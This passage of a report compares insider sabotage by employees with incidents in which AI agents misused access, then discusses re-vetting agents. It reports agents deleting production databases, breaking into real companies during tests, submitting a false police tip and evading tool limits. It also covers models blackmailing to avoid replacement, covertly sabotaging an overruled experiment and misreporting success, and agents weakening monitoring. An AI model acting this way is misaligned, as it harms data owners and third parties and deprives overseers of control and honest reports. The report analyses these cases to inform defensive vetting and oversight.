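Opexus shut out one brother on time and left the other connected for about an hour. Other accounts differ on the details. Claims Journal reports that Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the breach, counted a little over 30 deleted databases and placed the deletions during the meeting. The Justice Department wrote after Sohaib's trial that the deletions took several hours. In every account, Muneeb still had a working connection after learning that he had lost his job.

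Opexus restored some of the data, but its own investigation found that some could not be recovered. Several agencies told requesters that information requests filed over a four-day period had been lost. At the Export-Import Bank, the period was a month. The company conceded to CyberScoop that it had not handled the dismissals "in an appropriate manner".

If Opexus had disconnected both men before the meeting, it would probably have saved the databases but not prevented all of the harm. Closing an account does not recover data that its holder has already copied. The EEOC files were already on a laptop in Muneeb's possession, and he had also taken about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. Prosecutors say he was still using stolen logins to get into people's airline, hotel and bank accounts in December 2025, nearly ten months after Opexus fired him. Disconnecting the men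 also would not have stopped an accomplice from wiping both brothers' company laptops three days after the meeting.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026.

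Like Opexus, some earlier employers gave notice before they had cut off access. In *USA v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (Boggs, 2015), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who lost his job on the evening of August 23, 2012 and then attacked Toyota's computers. Toyota's investigators traced the attack to his company laptop and his own user account, according to the ruling. One employer in the 2005 study told a graphic artist, who had also built its website, that it planned to suspend him. He connected remotely later that day and defaced the site.

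Managers may have decent reasons for this order of events. They want to hear the employee's side before they act, and an employee whose login stops working will guess the news before anyone delivers it. But suspension is meant for such cases, and the employer can lift it if the facts turn out to be harmless.

### When the organization depends on the person it is removing

Cutting off Davis Lu's account set off the damage at his employer. Lu had been a software developer since 2007 at an Ohio company, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as the power equipment maker Eaton. A 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and system access, and he then began to sabotage the company's network. By August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and kept people from logging in, and he had deleted coworkers' profile files.

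Lu had also written a program that would lock out everyone else if the company disabled his account. On September 9, 2019, the company disabled it, and thousands of employees around the world lost access. The company estimated that his actions cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The Justice Department's two press releases differ on what happened to Lu that day. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says that the company terminated him. *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says that it placed him on leave and asked for his laptop, which fits better with both releases' statement that he was employed until October. Neither mentions any colleague reporting a concern about him. His internet searches on how to hide processes and delete files quickly would have been a strong warning, but investigators say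 they learned of them afterwards. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, with restitution to be decided later.

Disconnecting Muneeb Akhter before the meeting would have protected the databases, but disconnecting Lu without warning would still have triggered his program. Removing access quickly helps only if somebody else knows what the departing person built and what depends on that person's account. Lu's company should have found this out in 2018, when it reduced his access but left him able to put code on its servers. Requiring a second developer to review every change would have given someone a chance to see the program. Keeney and colleagues recommend such a two-person rule for system administration because an insider would then need an accomplice.

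An employee can also have this kind of power without writing any destructive code. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, was the only person with the passwords to the devices that ran the city's main network. When his managers wanted to take him off the job in July 2008, he refused to give up the passwords. The network kept running, but nobody else could administer it for days. Childs gave the passwords to the mayor from jail. He argued that he was protecting the network from incompetent people. A jury convicted him in 2010 of denying the city access to its own system, and he received a four-year sentence.

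San Francisco's managers could not revoke Childs's access because only he could change who had it. He stole and deleted nothing, which makes his case an unusual example of insider harm. His managers had created much of the risk by letting one person hold every password.

Keeney and colleagues describe two employers that were in the same position and suffered more. At a defense manufacturer, the administrator who had built the network alone moved all the software for its production processes onto one server, then bullied a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his colleagues, code he had planted deleted the last copy on the server. The company estimated the cost at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. At the other company, a lead developer had made sure he held the only copy of the source code for a critical application. After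 a demotion he wiped his laptop, and the company needed months to recover the code from him.

In each of these cases, one person held the only passwords, the only backup or the only copy of the code before the harm began. A manager could have noticed and corrected this without judging that person's character.

### The 49 sabotage cases

Famous cases might be unusual, so the wider study is a useful check. Keeney and colleagues looked for incidents in the United States between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former employees or contractors deliberately misused computer access. They kept only cases from industries such as banking, telecommunications, food and government services in which the main aim was to sabotage the organization or harm a particular person. Other reports covered theft and fraud for money.

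The researchers found the cases in news and court databases and in Secret Service files. For each case, they read investigative and court records, interviewed investigators and company staff where they could, and answered several hundred questions about the insider and the attack. They worked backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. Information was sometimes missing, so some percentages are based on fewer than the full 49 cases.

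Former employees and contractors made up 59% of the insiders. Of these, employers had fired 48% and laid off 7%, while 38% had resigned. A policy of quickly disconnecting only people who leave on bad terms would therefore have missed many of them. Most had held technical jobs, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when hired.

Only 43% of the insiders in the study still had authorized access when they attacked. Another 26% had left, but their employers had not disabled their access. The remaining 31% attacked after their employers had disabled their access.

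The accounts that insiders used help to explain how they got back in:

| Account used in the attack | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Another person's username and password | 33% |
| The insider's own username and password | 30% |
| An unauthorized account that the insider had created | 20% |
| A shared group account, such as one for all administrators | 15% |
| A company account | 13% |

Some insiders used more than one kind. Closing the departing person's own account deals only with the second row. In the 26 cases with information about shared passwords, 65% of the organizations had not changed them when the employee left. More than half of the attacks used only remote access, so taking back an office pass would not have stopped them.

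The study also supports the impression that warning signs come before sabotage. Someone had noticed worrying or inappropriate behavior in 80% of the insiders, nearly always at work. But this category includes lateness, absence, arguments with coworkers and poor performance, which are too common for a manager to treat every administrator who shows them as a possible saboteur.

More specific warning signs were less common. In 31% of cases someone else, most often a coworker, knew something about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. One in five insiders had made a direct threat, almost always to a third person rather than the target. As with Teixeira, the people who had this information did not control access. Keeney and colleagues recommend a formal way to report concerns, anonymously if preferred, and arrangements for managers, security staff, personnel departments and lawyers to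 share what they know.

A negative event set off most of the attacks. The most common was job loss, in 47% of all cases, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. These figures support extra care around dismissals and demotions. They are weak evidence about leaks, because the study excluded cases that were not primarily sabotage. Teixeira and Snowden took their material while they were trusted members of staff, so a termination checklist would not have applied to them.

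The study's data are more than 20 years old, and some of the insiders connected over telephone lines. The age of the data matters less than it might, because in 2025 Opexus repeated one of the simplest errors the study describes.

### Why cases of harm cannot validate a warning sign

These cases came to the attention of courts, inspectors and researchers because every person in them did harm, which limits how much the cases reveal about prediction. The 80% figure is the share of saboteurs who had shown worrying behavior, but an employer needs to know the share of people with worrying behavior who go on to commit sabotage. The study does not show this because it includes nobody who quarreled with a manager, lost a promotion and then did no harm.

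Many people show warning signs and never do harm. The Army trial of automated checks found unreported derogatory information on more than one person in five. If half of all harmless administrators also arrive late or argue with colleagues at some point, finding this behavior in 80% of saboteurs is only weak evidence against the next person who does it. Because saboteurs are rare, nearly everyone who behaves this way would still be innocent.

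Hindsight also makes warning signs seem clearer than they were. Once investigators know that someone planted destructive code, they see an irritable email from the year before as a warning, though the same email would seem unimportant in the file of an employee who retired peacefully. Keeney and colleagues add that organizations often conceal insider attacks, even from the police, so the cases in their study may not be typical even of sabotage. The study also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered.

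A stronger study would compare saboteurs with colleagues who had similar jobs, access and grievances but did no harm. An even stronger one would record warning signs before any sabotage occurred and then track everyone over time. Both designs are difficult because sabotage is so rare, and the second would need very large numbers of employees.

The same selection affects judgements about the people who stayed silent. Teixeira's colleagues were wrong to withhold what they knew. But other supervisors have surely kept a minor concern to themselves without any bad result, and inspectors general don't write reports about those cases. The Teixeira case therefore doesn't show that hesitation usually does harm. It better supports the conclusion that the decision should not have rested with his colleagues, because some had only part of the information and those who knew most of it held back for fear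 of an overreaction. A review with milder options than ending someone's career might have made it easier for them to speak up.

Selection also distorts the finding that 31% of the saboteurs attacked after their employers had disabled their access. An angry former administrator who tries an old password and gives up when it fails will rarely appear in a court record. Disabling access therefore probably fails in far fewer than 31% of cases, though no one has measured the true rate.

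Case evidence is much better at showing how a safeguard fails than at showing which warning signs predict an attack. One administrator who returns through a forgotten remote connection proves that closing an account does not always end access. No comparison group is needed, because the claim is about how the system works, not how often people turn on their employers. The lessons about removing access therefore deserve more confidence than the lists of warning signs. They are also easier to act on. An organization can change a shared password in a few minutes when someone leaves, without accusing anyone. Acting on a quarrel or a bad mood will usually mean investigating an innocent person.

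## What have AI agents done with the access they were given?

In most published incident reports, AI agents did harm while trying to finish a task they were given, whereas many of the human insiders in court records acted out of resentment or on principle. Some agents deleted data they should have left alone, and others broke into systems unrelated to the task. Nearly all of the incident reports date from July 2025 or later, and the most detailed come from AI companies writing about their own models.

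### Deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a service for writing and hosting software. The agent could change the production database, which held the application's real records. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the database, including records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had deleted the data and had panicked after a query came back empty. It also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

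Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and called the deletion unacceptable. The company then began separating development databases from production ones, which effectively explains the deletion, since an agent doing development work had been able to change live data. The agent's own explanation, "I panicked," is much weaker evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer, such as one a person might write.

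In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on a Claude Opus model, was doing routine work for a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found a key in the company's code, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and its backups. The agent then apologized, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Nobody had meant the agent to use the key, but somebody had left it where anyone reading the code could find it, much as employers in the 2005 sabotage study left old passwords working.

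Three months later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov (2026) reported the incident in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), a headline that quotes the model's message to the developer. Antipov saw the incident as a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can cause.

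Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, though Cyera sells products for controlling what agents can access. In one case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

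Goel (2026) argues in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that most security risks in these agents come from permissions rather than new kinds of software flaw. An agent may have more powerful tools than its task requires, or it may inherit whatever credentials are available on the machine where it runs. Goel tested the first problem by giving an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a task that required only reading and writing files. In 4 of 10 runs, the agent ran system commands instead. Ten runs of one agent can't establish a general rate, but the result is consistent with the PocketOS case, in which the agent used a more powerful credential than its task required because that credential was available.

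### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack before it releases them. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during these exercises.

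The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't list which systems were part of the exercise. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
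|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials stolen from a security company that had installed it | Argued that everything was simulated and continued |
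| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic noticed none of this at the time. On July 21, 2026, its competitor OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. The search began on July 23 and turned up three of the incidents within a day, the oldest from April. Anthropic at first managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

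In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which had happened in January, in a set of transcripts the review had missed. The company then searched more broadly, through about 481 million transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 intrusion had the worst effects. In four runs, the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. By September, the company was more concerned about Mythos 5, which had made extensive efforts to get around the registration requirements of PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package it uploaded was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

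In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had mistaken real targets for parts of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

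The new explanation rests partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the run, without the history. These copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real.

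The other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own in the original run, kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Both explanations are partly true, since Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But the September explanation matters more to an organization deciding what an agent may access, because a model's tendency to explain away warnings stays with it in every job, even after engineers have fixed a misconfigured network.

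That tendency seems to have weakened but not disappeared. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say how they would have acted on a real network.

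The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

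### Web forms, paywalls and a false police tip

The security exercises instructed models to attack something, so they are a poor guide to ordinary work. The cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 are milder but closer to what an office agent does. They come from other evaluations and from the company's own internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

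- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-reading tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request, and described the real-world effects as minimal. According to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the company found these cases during a review that started in July. It has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

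On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a web page. It was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen pages at the time. Philadelphia's police identified themselves as the recipient. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip and the model's instructions. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

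The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence. When Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the paywalls and the web-reading tool well, but it fits the police tip less well because no restriction was blocking the model. The model had to come up with a task for a page about a murder, and it fabricated a witness. A human temp with the same instructions would have known not to do that, although no rule on the list prohibited it.

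### Experiments that supplied a motive

The model did not face a threat to itself in any of these incidents. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested how 16 models from several developers act when they do face one. In the best-known scenario, the model managed email for a fictional company and was instructed to pursue a particular goal, such as strengthening American industry. It read in its email that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers tested whether the model would use the affair to stop the replacement.

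In one test scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched their assigned goal. Some models misbehaved when they faced only replacement or only a conflict of goals, but they almost never did when they faced neither. In one test, explicitly telling the model not to exploit personal information reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still far too high for such an instruction to count as a safeguard.

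Press accounts have sometimes exaggerated these numbers. The Jerusalem Post wrote of misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, but 96% was the highest blackmail rate in one scenario. The researchers had refined that scenario to encourage blackmail, putting the secret and the threat side by side in a short set of emails and leaving the model few other ways to protect its goal. A real inbox contains thousands of irrelevant messages, and an agent using one can usually appeal to somebody. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behavior in real deployments.

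The models may also have treated the scenario as a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to judge this before it acted, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it classified the situation as real and in 6.5% of those in which it classified it as a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as play-acting, and it means that a good score from a model that recognizes the test is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

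Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer resort to blackmail in Anthropic's test scenarios, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic traces the original behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says it has trained the behavior out. But when it released Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results from these scenarios. The model's output often included statements that it was being evaluated, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior to be representative, according to the model's documentation, quoted by Willison (2025).

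Newer scenarios have produced different failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory. Each model had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post messages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, reported success and admitted the change only when asked directly.

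Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and only in one run. But every model openly overrode the team in some runs, for instance by putting the job on hold and telling everyone. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs. Halting work without permission is a problem even when the agent announces it, but a much less serious one than sabotage.

In a second scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was hiding a payment from investors. In some runs it helped him. In another it leaked the facts to the company's lawyer, then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Many people would approve of these disclosures, but Pistillo and colleagues would count similar disclosures of sensitive government information as potential leaks, just as an agency treats a principled leaker as an insider threat.

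Lynch and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model's. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test does not obviously explain the sabotage.

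### Agents compared with human insiders

Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study wanted revenge, but only one publicly reported incident involving an agent plausibly stemmed from a grievance. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues interpret as an attempt to coerce him into accepting the code. If so, even this case was partly overreach, because the agent was still trying to get its work approved.

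Cases of agents seeking money are about as rare. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had mined cryptocurrency on the company's processors without being told to. Mythos 5 also looked for money during its break-in, but to pay for something it needed to register an account. These cases look more like side effects of training or steps toward a goal than like greed. Nobody has established what motives, if any, the systems had, and Anthropic's change of mind between July and September shows how unreliable a model's own account of its reasons can be.

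Human insiders usually hide what they do, as Schulte and Lu did. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in its four break-ins, but finding them still took days to months because nobody was reading the transcripts.

Reading the transcripts is not always enough either. Anthropic later tested several automated monitors on the break-ins. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Others, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too.

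Agents have shown a few signs of dishonesty outside experiments. Replit's agent gave Lemkin false information about recovering his data, though it may have been mistaken. SecurityWeek mentions two internal incidents in which agents weakened monitoring because they read ordinary coding requests as allowing it. One of the agents also answered untruthfully about what it had done. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This looks like the beginning of concealment, but it appeared only in questioning after the attack.

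A foreign intelligence service that wants to recruit an employee may need months to find a weakness and build trust. To influence an AI agent, an attacker may only have to put text where the agent will read it. In Goel's experiment, the agent followed instructions planted in a code repository in 9 of 10 runs. In August 2025, attackers added malicious code to Nx, a widely used tool for building software. On machines that had AI coding agents installed, the code prompted the agents to look for files containing passwords and keys. Screening those agents for loyalty would not have helped, because they were obeying whoever wrote the latest instruction.

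The incidents also differ in whether the agents had been granted the access they used. The Claude models in the four break-ins were outside attackers with no accounts at the organizations they broke into. They had a network connection that Anthropic did not know about, and they obtained the rest of their access themselves. Lemkin's case is the clearest insider incident of the set, because Replit's agent used a permission it had. The PocketOS agent falls in between, because it was legitimately working for the company but used a key meant for something else. An inventory of the permissions an organization had granted would therefore have missed much of the access that agents used.

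Agents can do damage far faster than people. Muneeb Akhter's deletions took about an hour, while Mallett puts the PocketOS deletion at nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. No human reviewer could have intervened in time. The security break-ins took between 10 and 34 hours per run, so someone checking once an hour could have stopped any of them early.

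### The cases nobody has looked for

Published incidents probably overrepresent obvious accidents, such as deleting a company's database, and underrepresent actions that are much easier to overlook, such as copying a database, submitting a false form or reading files that a task doesn't require. Anthropic found its less obvious cases by searching stored transcripts, and it started searching only because OpenAI had published an incident of its own. Most organizations that use agents have no comparable archive or staff to search it, and a company that did find something would have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

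This especially weakens the evidence on motive. An agent covertly serving an outsider or its own purposes would be among the hardest to catch, so the scarcity of known cases is only modest evidence that such agents are rare. Accounts of what caused the incidents also come largely from companies that sell the models. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the four break-ins. None of the database deletions has received as much scrutiny.

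Like the human cases, these incidents do not show how common misconduct is. Some of the few published rates come from Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. These figures cover only what the monitors recognized. Even so, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 workarounds in every million outputs.

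## What would continuous vetting of an agent check, and when?

RAND (2019) described continuous vetting of people as an ongoing review of "the background of an individual" whom the government has already found eligible. An agent has no background in that sense, and its account name can stay the same while everything behind the name changes. A company can instead vet the agent configuration by testing it before granting access and again after a significant change, and by reviewing the agent's trajectories in between.

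### What a judgement about an agent covers

A judgement that an agent is reliable holds only for the configuration tested. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording an agent's consent to the rules of the services it uses, explains why such a judgement should not be tied to the agent's identifier. A running copy may last minutes or hours, and the next copy with the same identifier may use a different model or different tools. If the first copy's model correctly interpreted a ban on sharing data, that is little evidence that the second copy will do so.

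The proposal therefore adds a fingerprint, a short string computed from the model's name, the list of tools, and settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions given to an agent before any task). If any of these changes, so does the fingerprint, and the agent must be checked against every rule again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests a stricter version, which also covers memory and ties the fingerprint to the agent's credentials, so that any change would make the credentials useless until someone reauthorized the agent. This would help with agents that alter themselves. For example, a coding agent that installs a software package can then do whatever the package can do, which may be far more than anyone approved.

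The strict version would be hard to use in practice because many agents write to memory during every task, so their credentials would keep failing. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions also changes the fingerprint as completely as deleting the word "never". The fingerprint shows that something changed, but a person or a test still has to determine whether the change matters.

A single model can come in configurations that warrant different access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organizations it has vetted. A company that tested only Fable 5.1 would not know how Mythos 5.1 handles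 requests that Fable's safeguards block.

A judgement about an agent can also go out of date when its model, tools and credentials haven't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its tests under certain assumptions about market volatility and data quality. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, Shajari proposes reducing the agent's authority, for instance by lowering its trading limits or requiring human approval, and restoring it when new evidence justifies that. Shajari has tested the method only with a simulated broker, but the reasoning applies elsewhere. For example, a coding agent that passed its tests while the company kept hourly backups of a database should have less access to that database if the backups stop.

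### One fault in many copies

Copies of one configuration share its faults, but a fault might not appear in every run. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs, and someone who had read only the other 34 would have thought the model was safe to use.

This makes small tests unreliable. If every run carried the same risk, a company that tried the exercise ten times would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs, the company would need about 3,000 runs. A company with many copies of an agent might do that many runs of real work in a day, so it might discover the fault in its own systems rather than in a test.

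When a serious fault turns up, its cause determines which other agents need checking. A fault in the model affects every agent that runs on it, whatever its job, while a careless line in the instructions affects only the agents that received it. A tool with too much power is dangerous whichever model uses it.

Some faults extend beyond one developer's models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined the British incident for the institute (AISI), reports that the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5 but that models from other companies showed similar results. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies, accordingly treats serious misbehavior by any company's model as evidence, which a developer should address when reporting on its own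 models.

Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to its own models. When it released Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after the break-ins by earlier models during security tests. This is a reasonable precaution for models that come from the same developer and much the same training, although it would be unfair to mark down an employee for what a predecessor had done.

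A fault in one copy is also a reason to search the old trajectories of the others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's widest search of this kind. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. An organization can search on this scale only if it stored the trajectories before it knew what it would be looking for.

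### Tests before access

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides the oversight of AI systems into auditing before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigating incidents afterwards. The audit is closest to a background investigation, but a tester can put an agent into a situation and watch what it does, while an investigator has to infer what a person might do from their past behavior.

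Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the abilities a model would need to do harm and hide it. Opportunity depends on its permissions and on how well people watch it. The tests they recommend for motive include honeypots, in which the model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer's interests. They expect that arguments based on a model's inability to do harm will weaken as models improve, and think that arguments about motive will probably matter most in the long run. This conclusion is awkward because they also acknowledge that motive is hard to measure.

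A developer can run such tests at length. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before its own staff could use it, with checks for whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. A company that only buys access to a model usually has to rely on published results, which may concern a slightly different model or a different question. METR (2026), for example, evaluated an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before publishing them. It assessed how far the model could speed up or automate AI research, which is important but would not help a bank decide whether to give an agent access to customer records.

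The buyer can fill the gap with a test that resembles the job. For a coding agent, a tester might copy the repository, leave an unrelated key in a configuration file and make the normal approval step fail. A reliable agent would report that it was stuck. An agent that used the key to carry on, as the PocketOS agent did, would fail the test, but no customers would be harmed.

### Changes that call for a new test

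An organization can't re-test an agent after a change it didn't notice. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading how well developers build and run agents, therefore includes fixed versions of models, prompts and third-party tools among its criteria, so that "behaviour doesn't change underneath the agent". Without fixed versions, a supplier could update the model without the organization noticing, and the changed agent would keep its existing access. The criteria also include tests that run automatically on changes and records that let someone inspect each run afterwards.

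The proposals for agents differ in detail, but between them they suggest a fairly long list of triggers:

- a new model version, or further training of the existing one
- edited instructions
- a new tool, plugin, learned skill or subagent (a helper that the main agent starts)
- a change in stored memory
- wider permissions
- a different person or organization behind the agent
- new rules from a service that the agent uses
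- operating conditions that earlier tests did not cover
- a serious and unforeseen incident

Proposals differ on how small a change should trigger a new check. Under the strictest fingerprint scheme, any change would. Delaney and colleagues would not require a new safety argument for a single new tool, a bug fix or an edited system prompt. But they warn that many small changes can add up to a much riskier system, so they also recommend a report every three months, in line with laws in California and New York. If a change or an incident seriously undermines the existing argument, they would give the developer 14 days to provide a new one.

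These thresholds are too loose for decisions about access, though they make sense for deciding when an AI developer should send regulators a new report. For a coding agent, permission to deploy may be a single new tool, but it lets the agent release a faulty change to customers instead of only proposing it. An agent also should not keep its full access for 14 days while someone works out whether the evidence for trusting it still holds.

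An organization could instead match the tests to the change. A spelling correction in the agent's instructions might need only the automatic tests, while a new model version, or control over a live service, would require the full set. Small edits would count towards the next full re-test, and the organization would also run a full re-test on a fixed date to catch anything missed by the tests that changes trigger. To reduce costs, it could adopt another rule from Delaney and colleagues, who let developers reuse recent, still-valid results from expensive tests.

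Outside testing does not always keep up with new versions. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). METR tested Mythos 5.1, and AISI later tested Mythos 5.2. But a company that approved only models AISI had tested should have kept its agents on Mythos 5 that month, even if the supplier recommended an upgrade.

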